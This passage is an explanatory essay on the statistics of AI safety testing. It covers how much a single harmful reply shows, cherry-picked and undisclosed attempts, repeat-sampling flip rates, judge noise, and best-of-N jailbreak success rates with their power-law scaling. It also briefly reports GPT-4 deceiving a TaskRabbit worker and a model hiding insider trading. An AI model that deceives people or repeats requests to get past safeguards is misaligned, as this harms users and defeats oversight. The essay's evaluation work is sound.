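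Undisclosed attempts greatly weaken the evidence from a harmful reply. On a first attempt, such a reply favors a harmful-reply probability of 0.5 over one of 0.001 by 500 to 1. If the tester made 100 attempts and published any success, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1, because even the safer model had a 9.5% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. With 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. The reply still shows that the model can produce harmful output, but it is then weak evidence of how often the model does so.

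If the tester discloses the refusals, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the model refused 13 times and gave a harmful reply on the 14th attempt. If p is the probability of a harmful reply on each attempt, the probability of that sequence is p(1 − p)¹³. This is about 16 times as high for a p of 0.001 as for a p of 0.5, because the 13 refusals together outweigh the harmful reply.

Choosing the prompt afterwards has a similar effect. A tester who writes 20 different prompts, each with a 3% chance of a harmful reply, has a 46% chance of getting at least one. Selection can also happen when nobody retries. If 200 people each send a prompt once in the week of a launch, and p is 1%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them receives a harmful reply. Each person has run an honest single-sample test, but the harmful reply is the most likely to become news. Enthusiasts can mislead in the other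 direction by retrying until the model refuses. If p is 90%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one refusal.

### Disputes over the missing attempts

The weight of sample outputs as evidence can depend on how many attempts it took to get them. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train models. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*, the complaint's exhibits contained hundreds of examples of a model producing near-verbatim copies of Times articles when given snippets of them. OpenAI (2024) called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to copy or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts".

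OpenAI alleged in a later court filing that the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Blasts Times, Says Newspaper Paid Hacker For 'Anomalous' Results*. Bloomberg Government reports that the company also accused the Times of not disclosing the parameters it used to prompt the models.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Even if they are accurate, they do not show that the copying never happens, and OpenAI concedes that it sometimes does by calling it a "rare bug". The two sides disagree about how often it happens, and the number of examples alone is not enough to determine that. Three hundred copies from 30,000 attempts would be a rate of 1%, while three hundred from 600 would be 50%. The prompts matter too, because a request that already includes a long excerpt from an article may have a much higher p than one a typical reader would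 send.

Organizers can prevent this kind of dispute by recording every attempt. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes software that logged every prompt and output, so that participants could not mislead the judges by selecting only the failures. In several cases, the judges found that a participant's claim did not match the log.

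In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such moments without working out how often similar combinations would occur by chance. The field lost its funding after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee and its trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. They recommend that researchers who publish a striking example also report how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances.

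### Stopping at the first harmful reply

Some testers count their attempts but stop as soon as the model gives a harmful reply. If this happens on attempt N, the obvious estimate of p is 1/N, which is too high on average.

Suppose that p is 10%. One run in ten succeeds on the first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%. Those runs alone contribute 0.1 × 100%, or ten percentage points, to the average estimate. That already equals the true rate, and every other run adds something more. The exact average is

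E[1/N] = Σ (1/n) · p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

This is about 26% when p is 10% and about 4.7% when p is 1%, so the relative error is larger for rarer behavior.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a correction while working on how to count rare things. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), he pointed out that nobody can know how large a sample to take without a rough idea of p. A count of 1,000 blood cells might put the frequency of one type at 20%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes require. It might instead put the frequency at 1%, with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is large compared with the estimate.

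The alternative is to keep sampling until a chosen number of harmful replies, r, has occurred. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that the unbiased estimate of p is then (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of attempts. Unbiased means that the estimate equals p on average. Intuitively, the formula leaves the last reply out of both counts because the stopping rule guarantees that it is harmful.

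For r = 2, the proof is short. The second harmful reply comes on attempt n with probability (n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², because the first could have come on any of the n − 1 earlier attempts. Multiplying by the estimate 1/(n − 1) leaves p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻². Summing this over all n from 2 upward gives the estimate's average value, p² × 1/p = p. A tester whose second harmful reply came on attempt 21 should therefore estimate p as 1/20, or 5%, rather than 2/21, or 9.5%.

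The correction does not work if the tester stopped at the first harmful reply. With r = 1, the formula gives 0 for every run longer than one attempt, and 0/0 if the first attempt succeeds. The tester can continue until a second harmful reply, or publish N and explain the stopping rule.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) cites a bound on the error when sampling continues until r successes occur. If r is at least 3, the mean squared error divided by p² is below 1/(r − 2), whatever the true rate p. Counting each harmful reply as a success, a tester who stops at the sixth keeps the root-mean-square error below half of the true rate. But reaching r successes takes r/p attempts on average, so the tester would need about 600 attempts if p were 1%.

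### Comparing two models by one reply each

Testers often compare a new model with a rival by sending each the same prompt once. Suppose model A gives a harmful reply 30% of the time and model B does so 10% of the time, so B is safer on this prompt.

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful, B refuses (right order) | 0.3 × 0.9 | 27% |
| A refuses, B harmful (wrong order) | 0.7 × 0.1 | 7% |
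| Both harmful or both refuse (tie) | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 | 66% |

If one model gives harmful replies 10% of the time and another 30%, comparing one reply from each puts them in the right order only 27% of the time. The most common result is a tie, usually with two refusals, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the models are equally safe. When the replies differ, the harmful one comes from the less safe model 79% of the time, which is useful but far from conclusive evidence. Two models that both had a rate of 30% would appear to differ in 42% of such tests.

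Smaller differences are harder to detect. Suppose the overall rates in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, 52.5% for GPT-5 and 43.3% for GPT-4o, also applied to one particular prompt. A single reply from each model would then make GPT-5 look worse 30% of the time and GPT-4o look worse 21% of the time.

Two models that are equally likely to give a harmful reply can appear to differ if one is tested more often. Suppose that each model has a 10% chance of replying harmfully to a prompt, and a reporter sends the prompt ten times to the new model but only once to the old one. There is a 59% chance that the new model gives at least one harmful reply while the old one refuses. There is only a 3.5% chance of the reverse, in which the new model refuses every time and the old one gives a harmful reply.

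### When one case may be enough

Defenders of single findings argue that when the potential harm is severe, one verified case can justify action before anyone knows the rate. Accurate instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if the model produces them only by chance, whereas a chimpanzee that signs "water bird" by chance has not shown that it understands language. Even a low rate of harmful replies may also be a concern for a product with many users. If people send a dangerous request 100,000 times a year and the model gives a harmful reply 0.1% of the time, the expected number of harmful replies is 100 a year.

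Researchers sometimes make this kind of limited claim explicitly. Summerfield and colleagues quote a paper on a model that traded on inside information in a simulated company and then concealed it. The paper describes its single example as an "existence proof" and says that it does not aim to draw conclusions about how likely the behavior is in practice. Summerfield and colleagues welcome such caveats but warn that they often disappear when other people cite the work.

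The argument depends on the case being genuine, which can be hard to establish from a short account. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to block bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the researcher led the model towards the lie. If the case involves harmful instructions, an expert also needs to check that they would work.

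The judges at DEF CON initially rejected individual harmful replies as proof of a flaw, because they might reflect chance in sampling rather than a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues report that the judges then began paying $50 for interesting single-prompt findings and kept a $500 payment for evidence of a more general failure. Participants submitted so many single examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts that conceal a harmful intent to get past safeguards, that the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer who began with single examples went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

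McGregor and colleagues still recommend rewarding single findings, within limits, because they can lead to stronger evidence. This seems right for most harms. A developer that receives hundreds of single cases needs rates to decide which to fix first, and proof that a failure is possible does not help a customer choose between two models that can both fail. For the gravest harms, waiting for a rate could do more harm than acting on a false alarm, especially when the fix is easy or temporary. In the same post that accused the Times of cherry-picking, OpenAI says that in July 2023 it took down a ChatGPT feature immediately after learning that the feature could reproduce content in unintended ways. The company does not say how often this had happened.

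## How often does the verdict change when a prompt is repeated?

A single reply can mislead only when p, the probability of a harmful reply, is strictly between 0 and 1. To find out how common such prompts are, researchers send each prompt many times and count flips, which are changes of label between samples. Small open models flip on roughly a quarter of harmful prompts in 20 attempts. But the judge that labels the replies causes some of those flips, and many are between a refusal and a partial reply rather than a full answer.

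### Twenty replies to each of 876 prompts

The estimate of a quarter comes from the October 2026 version of Larsen's study. The 876 prompts are direct harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no tricks for getting past safeguards. The four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial reply or full compliance, and a prompt counted as flipping if its 20 labels were not all the same.

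| Model | Prompts that flipped | 95% interval | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 16.0–21.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 23.4–29.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 24.4–30.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 24.9–30.8% | 92.5% |

Qwen 3 refused most often and flipped on the most prompts, while Gemma refused least often and flipped on the fewest. A low flip rate is not a sign of safety, because a model that answered every harmful request every time would never flip.

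The flip rate also depends on how many samples the researcher takes, because a prompt counts as flipped whether one label in 20 differs or the labels split evenly. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time and answers it 5% of the time, five samples have a 23% chance of including both labels, and 20 samples have a 64% chance. With 100 samples per prompt, Larsen would probably have found more flips in the same models.

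Those 20 samples span four temperatures, so some flips may reflect the change in temperature. When the temperature was fixed, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped across five runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1. One would expect a rise from the softmax formula.

At temperature 0 the seeds have no effect, so the five runs are repeats, and any flips must come from rounding errors or the judge. In Kadadekar's batching experiments, which also used greedy decoding, only 0.51% of safety comparisons showed changes before correction. Larsen's rate may be higher partly because it counts any disagreement among five replies, and because the Claude judge was sampling at random.

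Unstable prompts were concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, so the size of this effect is approximate. It may still limit how far the results generalize, because a benchmark of only weapons requests might show far fewer flips from the same models.

Larsen also found that, within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates had less stable labels (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70), and concluded that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. This is plausible, but the correlation follows partly from the definitions, because a prompt that a model always refuses has zero compliance and perfect stability. Since refusals made up about four-fifths or more of the replies, many of the prompts with any compliance would also have had mixed labels.

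### What agreement with the majority measures

Larsen estimated how often a one-shot test would give the wrong label, which a flip rate does not directly show. The estimate used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often a small number of samples gave the same label as the majority of all five at the same temperature. A larger Llama model was the judge.

| Temperature | One sample | Three samples |
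|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When Larsen pooled all 20 samples across the four temperatures, one sample matched the majority 92.5% of the time.

These figures make a single sample look more reliable than it is. Larsen calls the majority label the "ground truth", but the sample under test is one of the five that determine it. If a model refused a prompt exactly half the time and answered it in full the other half, one label would not help predict the next. Yet one sample would still match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, on average. The majority of three samples from the group would match 81% of the time, and the majority of all five would match 100% of the time. One sample would match the majority of five fresh samples only 50% of the time.

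A majority label can also hide a minority of harmful replies. If a model answers every harmful prompt 20% of the time, the majority label over 20 samples would be "refusal" for more than 99% of prompts, and the model would look almost perfectly safe. A one-sample test of 100 prompts would find about 20 harmful replies. Those 20 labels would count as errors by the majority standard, even though together they give the right average rate. Majority labels are reasonable for finding a model's usual response to a prompt, but a safety tester normally needs to know how often harmful replies occur.

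Larsen also reports that an attacker needs a median of two queries to get a full answer, and presents this as a danger even for prompts that a model usually refuses. But the median covers only the 454 prompt-and-model pairs, out of 3,504, in which the model fully complied at least once in 20 samples. In the other 87%, the model never fully complied. If the expected number of queries is the reciprocal of the observed rate of full compliance, as is usual, a median of two means that in about half of the 454 pairs the model fully complied at least half the time, so it did not usually refuse those prompts.

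Selecting pairs this way also makes rare compliance look more common than it is. A prompt with a 1% chance of full compliance per sample has an 18% chance of producing it at least once in 20 samples. If it does, its observed rate is at least 5%, so the expected number of queries needed to get full compliance appears to be 20 or fewer when it is 100.

The study originally recommended taking at least three samples per prompt, and that advice remains in the body and conclusion of the October version. The abstract now recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling across temperatures. The newer advice fits the data better, since three samples at temperature 1 matched the majority only 94.8% of the time. But both recommendations are meant to recover the majority label. One sample at temperature 0 may be enough for that without showing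 how often the model would comply at the temperature its users get.

### Does more sampling reveal more harm?

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and sampled each one much more often. The method borrows from reliability engineering, in which manufacturers stress a product to make faults appear sooner. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, received 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark built around risk categories in regulations and company policies. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

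The headline failure rates include more than unsafe replies, because Broadwater counts any reply that is not both safe and coherent as a failure. Gibberish therefore counts, as does a reply to a harmful request that gives no dangerous detail but never explicitly refuses, such as an academic discussion of the topic. The paper shows how much this definition matters for two of the models at temperature 0.

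| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent replies, which made up 6.1% of its output. Such replies are a product defect, but they do not help anyone commit a crime. Gemma is less safe than GPT-OSS-20B under all three definitions, but the size of the gap varies more than fourfold depending on the definition.

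Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides such differences. With three samples per prompt, the two models had nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. The scoring rule gives 1 for a safe reply, 0.5 for one without an explicit refusal, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Applying the same rule to the 100-sample results gives Gemma 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141, or about 0.88, and GPT-OSS-20B about 0.92.

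The number of samples cannot explain this drop. Three samples per prompt have the same expected average as 100, and with 270 replies the standard error from random sampling would be less than 0.02, but Gemma's score fell by 0.10. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, perhaps how the replies were scored. In a companion paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), three samples per prompt were enough to find an average failure rate of 14.4% across the same four models, with one model at about 31.9%.

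Sampling each prompt more times shows which ones fail occasionally. In the companion paper, 81.7% of prompt-and-model pairs had no failures in three samples. In the longer paper, every model had a smaller share of failure-free prompts with more samples than with three. This is expected because each extra sample is another chance for a failure.

Temperature had little effect on the average failure rate in Broadwater's comparison, which used the same prompts and equal numbers of samples at each temperature. The rate stayed roughly level for GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. This is compatible with Larsen's finding that flips become more common as temperature rises. A higher temperature could lead a model to answer some prompts it used to refuse and refuse others it used to answer, which would add flips while the changes cancel out in the average.

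In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) make the stronger claim that testing one reply per prompt systematically underestimates a model's vulnerability. They generated up to five replies per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply appeared harmful. Under this rule, additional replies can only raise the success rate or leave it unchanged. Testing one reply per prompt does underestimate the chance that a user who repeats a prompt will get a harmful reply, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate of harmful replies.

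Luo and Gowda suggest that about three replies per prompt reveal most of the harmful behavior that testers can practically observe, but their evidence is weak. The models they tested include distilgpt2, a very small model with weak safety training, and two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Simple rules, such as checks for refusal phrases, labeled the replies. With three replies per prompt, distilgpt2 produced only 16 successes and a Gemma model produced 4. Four successes are too few to show when extra replies stop adding much, and a prompt with a 1% rate of harmful replies would usually look safe after three replies, or even after 30.

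### Rewording a prompt is a different experiment

Some researchers vary the wording of a request between attempts. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with 66 malicious requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, including requests for ransom notes, malware and programs that record keystrokes. Heverin then sent the model 25 reworded versions of each request. Some gave the model a role, such as a security researcher, while others added a hypothetical setting or changed the amount of detail requested. The study used hand-coded labels, which avoids relying on an inconsistent automated judge, although human coders can also be inconsistent.

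GPT-4.1 gave partial or full answers to 5.3% of the reworded prompts, and GPT-4o to 4.4%. When the same replies are grouped by original request, 31.8% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those to GPT-4o had at least one version that got such an answer.

The risk was concentrated in certain requests. If every reworded prompt to GPT-4.1 had independently had a 5.3% chance of success, about 74% of the original requests would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, but 31.8% did. The risk also varied widely with the kind of material requested. GPT-4.1 gave at least part of what the user wanted in 24% of attempts to obtain ransomware text and in none of the attempts to obtain malware code.

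Heverin describes these results as instability under small changes in wording, but the design cannot separate the effect of wording from chance because the study had no control group that sent the original request to the model 25 times unchanged. If the initial screening relied on one reply, the study could have included prompts that the model sometimes answers, and these could have produced harmful replies without any rewording.

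Some of the rewordings also changed the request itself. One group asked for a more abstract description, and another added limits such as keeping the answer high-level. A model could reasonably treat these as milder requests. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would need to send the original and each variant several times and compare their rates. An average over 25 wordings can be high even if each wording gets the same response every time it is sent.

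### Thin evidence on the largest models

Larsen leaves open whether larger or commercial models are as unstable as the four small ones. Few studies of frontier models, the most capable of their time, report repeated samples of the same harmful prompt. One exception is *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), a study for the Aithos Foundation. It tested six models on a scenario in which someone asks an insider for financial advice that would break insider-trading law.

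DeepSeek and Qwen each gave illegal advice about 3% of the time at temperature 0, but at 0.5 the rate was about 50% for DeepSeek and 25% for Qwen. Mistral's model had a high rate at temperature 0 that fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero at every temperature tested. A single test at temperature 0 would therefore have made DeepSeek and Qwen look much safer than they were at ordinary settings, and Mistral's model less safe. For Claude and GPT, one refusal would have given the right impression at any temperature.

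This is only one scenario, though, and it may be far from the point at which repeated runs of Claude and GPT models give different verdicts. Henselmans and Prinzhorn also saw 3–10% variation between runs at temperature 0. The models date from 2025, so newer versions could behave differently.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, provide indirect evidence. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each combination of task, model and supporting software four times under attack. It reports that attackers compromised 46.0% of combinations in an average single run, 51.0% in at least one of two runs, 53.4% in at least one of three, and 55.0% in at least one of four. It follows from these figures that about 45% of combinations were never compromised, 37% were compromised every time, and 18% had mixed results.

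One run would therefore have given the same verdict as the other three in about four cases out of five. *V³AST-Bench* cautions that even zero or four compromises in four runs does not establish that the outcome is certain. The 18% is not directly comparable with Larsen's flip rates, because it concerns whether an agent is compromised, while Larsen's rates concern whether a chatbot answers a forbidden question.

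Frontier models also vary on tasks unrelated to safety. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reran coding agents, some of them based on Claude Opus 5, on hard programming tasks. Repeating a run with no changes altered the outcome on a median of about 13% of tasks, while switching to a different model altered it on about 26%. High capability has evidently not made these agents' results repeatable. But an agent might narrowly succeed or fail on tasks this hard, and a model may be far more consistent when it refuses an obviously dangerous request.

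### When the reply stays the same and the label changes

A verdict may flip because of the judge and not the model. A researcher can measure this by giving the judge the same reply more than once. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which examines AI judges in wargames, uses the term "noise floor" for the number of outcomes that change when the same judge rules again on the same material. Differences between models or methods are hard to interpret unless they are clearly larger than the noise floor.

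Larsen estimated a noise floor from prompts that produced five character-for-character identical replies at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies to 643 prompts, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels for only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine (5.8%). The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

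The judge's inconsistency could account for a large share of Qwen 2.5's apparent instability. At temperature 0, the model had flips on 81 of the 876 prompts (9.2%), and at least nine of these came from the judge alone. If the judge were as inconsistent on the other prompts as on the 154 with identical replies, it would give mixed labels for about 51 of the 876 even if the model never varied. We don't know whether it was, because the replies to the other prompts differed, so those flips could have come from the model or the judge. The same check suggests that the judge caused very few of Llama's flips.

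Larsen recalculated the results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 using only replies that both judges labeled the same way, and the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop is an imprecise measure of judge error because discarding disputed replies may remove some that were borderline, and the judges may share mistakes that this check cannot detect.

The second check merged the three labels into two. With all three labels, the average flip rate across the four models was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when partial replies counted as harmful and to 11.4% when they counted as safe. For readers who care only about full answers, the relevant figure is 11.4%, or about one prompt in nine. That is less than half the three-label rate, but still enough to make a single refusal unreliable on some prompts.

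Official testing tools can give inconsistent verdicts without their users realizing it. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program that Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes. The program called its judge model without setting a temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. On items near the pass/fail boundary, the verdict changed between identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs.

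Setting the judge's temperature to 0 made its verdicts change less often but did not eliminate the changes. In Tamba's experiment, which made 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts when the judge was restricted to its most probable token. Because all seven items were borderline, the experiment does not show how often verdicts on ordinary items would change, but it does show that an unchanged model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

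Some newer judges do not allow a temperature of 0. Tamba notes that Anthropic has removed the setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated homework grading, found that the GPT-5 models it used required a temperature of at least 1. When 23 students' work was graded five times, 7.9% of GPT-5's labels for its confidence in a grade changed between runs, and 9.7% of GPT-5 mini's did. None of GPT-4.1's labels changed at temperature 0. Replacing an old judge with a more capable one may therefore introduce more random variation into a safety test.

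A judge model's verdict can be informative when it changes between runs of the same prompt. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that models asked to choose the safer of two replies sometimes changed their choice at temperature 0. Since rounding errors reverse only near-ties, a changed vote may mean that the judge rates both replies as about equally safe. The paper recommends running such judges several times and averaging the results, which would show when a decision is close.

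Averages over many replies are usually steadier than individual labels. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge repeatedly scored 30 fixed replies for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. The typical standard deviation of its scores for the same reply rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but averages of five scores per reply ranked the replies about equally well at every temperature. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded a set of medical answers again on another day. Some individual comparisons changed, but the overall conclusions did not.

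Averaging does not remove errors that mostly go one way, which is especially a problem when harmful replies are rare. Suppose a model produces 10 harmful replies and 990 refusals, and a judge randomly mislabels 2% of each group. On average, the judge will miss 0.2 harmful replies and wrongly flag about 20 refusals. The measured rate of harmful replies will be about 3%, when the true rate is 1%.

Replies can differ between runs even when the judge is consistent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that its judge gave repeatable results on fixed text. The researchers also generated replies to 200 prompts twice from the same four saved models, using greedy decoding. The models gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe replies in one run, and they ranked in a different order in the other. For each model, at most 1% of replies were identical in both runs.

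## What happens when a request is tried many times?

A person who wants a harmful answer can ignore the refusals and keep asking. Researchers call this best-of-N, which means repeating or varying a request up to N times and keeping any success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known results. With 10,000 attempts per request, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful reply to 89% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%.

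Both models date from 2024, so these figures are not a guide to current products. Readers also can't work out from them how often a single attempt succeeds. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a rate of 0.022%, or about one harmful reply in 4,500 attempts, would produce an 89% success rate after 10,000 attempts.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same technique on 159 harmful requests. With 1,000 attempts, GPT-4.1-mini gave a harmful reply to 93% of the requests according to one judge model and 89% according to another. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were 98% and 88%. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models, such as GPT-5.2, for budget reasons, so these rates can't be assumed to be typical of a developer's best-defended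 product.

### Why the one-attempt rate is not enough

The two hypothetical models with the same ASR@1, or one-attempt success rate, of 10% differ even more at 50 attempts than at ten. ASR@50 is 99.5% for the model with a p of 10% on every prompt, but still 10% for the model that always answers a tenth of the prompts and never answers the rest.

Any other distribution of the same average risk gives a result between these two. An extra attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so most later attempts on a prompt with a high p add nothing. Concentrating the risk on fewer prompts therefore lowers ASR@N. Heverin's tests of reworded requests fall in the middle of the range, with 25 attempts succeeding on fewer than half as many requests as they would have if the risk were spread evenly.

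Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured both rates by sending 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

The reason is that as the temperature rose, p fell for many prompts but increased slightly from almost zero for others. Suppose one prompt's rate falls from 60% to 55% and another's rises from 0 to 5%. Their average stays at 30%. Over 49 attempts, the first prompt is still almost certain to succeed, but the second goes from no chance to a 92% chance.

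One attack can look better than another only because it had more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 replies per request, while the established one had a single reply. Even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, a method has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two reported rates don't show which method works better per attempt.

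Repeating a request unchanged may work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a large comparison of attack methods and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2. At least one attempt succeeded on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods in the original comparison had reached 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, although that comparison used a different judge.

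The 83% overstates the danger because some of the prompts were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. But the result still shows that a paper claiming a powerful new attack should compare it with plain repetition, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

### Measuring the success rate at N

A tester who has sent a prompt at least N times can estimate its chance of success in N attempts directly. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, which comes from research on models that write code. If c of n replies were harmful, the estimate is

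1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N replies that contain no harmful one. If the attempts were independent, every such group is an equally good example of what N attempts would produce, and averaging over all of them gives an unbiased estimate. The mean of these estimates over all the prompts is then an estimate of ASR@N.

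Suppose a tester sends a prompt 20 times and gets one harmful reply. Half of all possible groups of ten replies include that one, so the estimated chance of getting at least one harmful reply in ten attempts is 50%. A simpler method takes the observed rate of 5% as p, the chance of a harmful reply on each attempt, and calculates 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. It gives estimates that are too low on average, because the chance of at least one harmful reply in N attempts rises steeply when p is small and then levels off. Overestimating p therefore raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

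The unbiased formula is undefined when N is greater than n. When N equals n, it gives 1 if any reply was harmful and 0 if none was, so each prompt contributes only one yes or no. Measuring ASR@10,000 directly on 159 requests would take up to 1.59 million replies, which most testers cannot afford. To forecast the result from fewer attempts, they need to know how the success rate grows with more attempts.

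### Why the average rises so slowly

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law over a wide range of N, with −log(ASR@N) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants for a given model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful reply. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts this share by the same factor.

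Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is puzzling. For any single prompt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially and so eventually far faster than any power law. They found this exponential decline for each prompt in Hughes and colleagues' data.

The explanation is that p varies between prompts. Suppose a third of the prompts have a p of 10%, a third 1% and a third 0.1%. The table gives the chance that every attempt has failed.

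| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Once the number of attempts is well above 1/p, nearly every prompt in a group has produced an unsafe output at least once. The remaining prompts have a lower p and need about ten times as many attempts. The average therefore falls slowly as long as some prompts have a still lower p. In this example no prompt has a p below 0.1%, so the average falls quickly after 1,000 attempts.

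A power law needs a continuing supply of prompts with ever smaller rates. After N attempts, the prompts that have never succeeded are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density of prompts near zero is Cpᵇ⁻¹ for some constants C and b, the share with p below 1/N is

∫ Cpᵇ⁻¹ dp = (C/b)N⁻ᵇ, with p running from 0 to 1/N.

This rough argument gives the right power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the exact result, that −log(ASR@N) approaches CΓ(b)N⁻ᵇ for large N, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this shape near zero.

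Llama 3 8B is an exception in the data. It gave a harmful reply to every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and its success rate rose faster than a power law. The explanation predicts this, because the model had no group of prompts with extremely low rates to slow the average down. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account, but derives the growth from the number of prompts whose probability of a safe reply is close to one.

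### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

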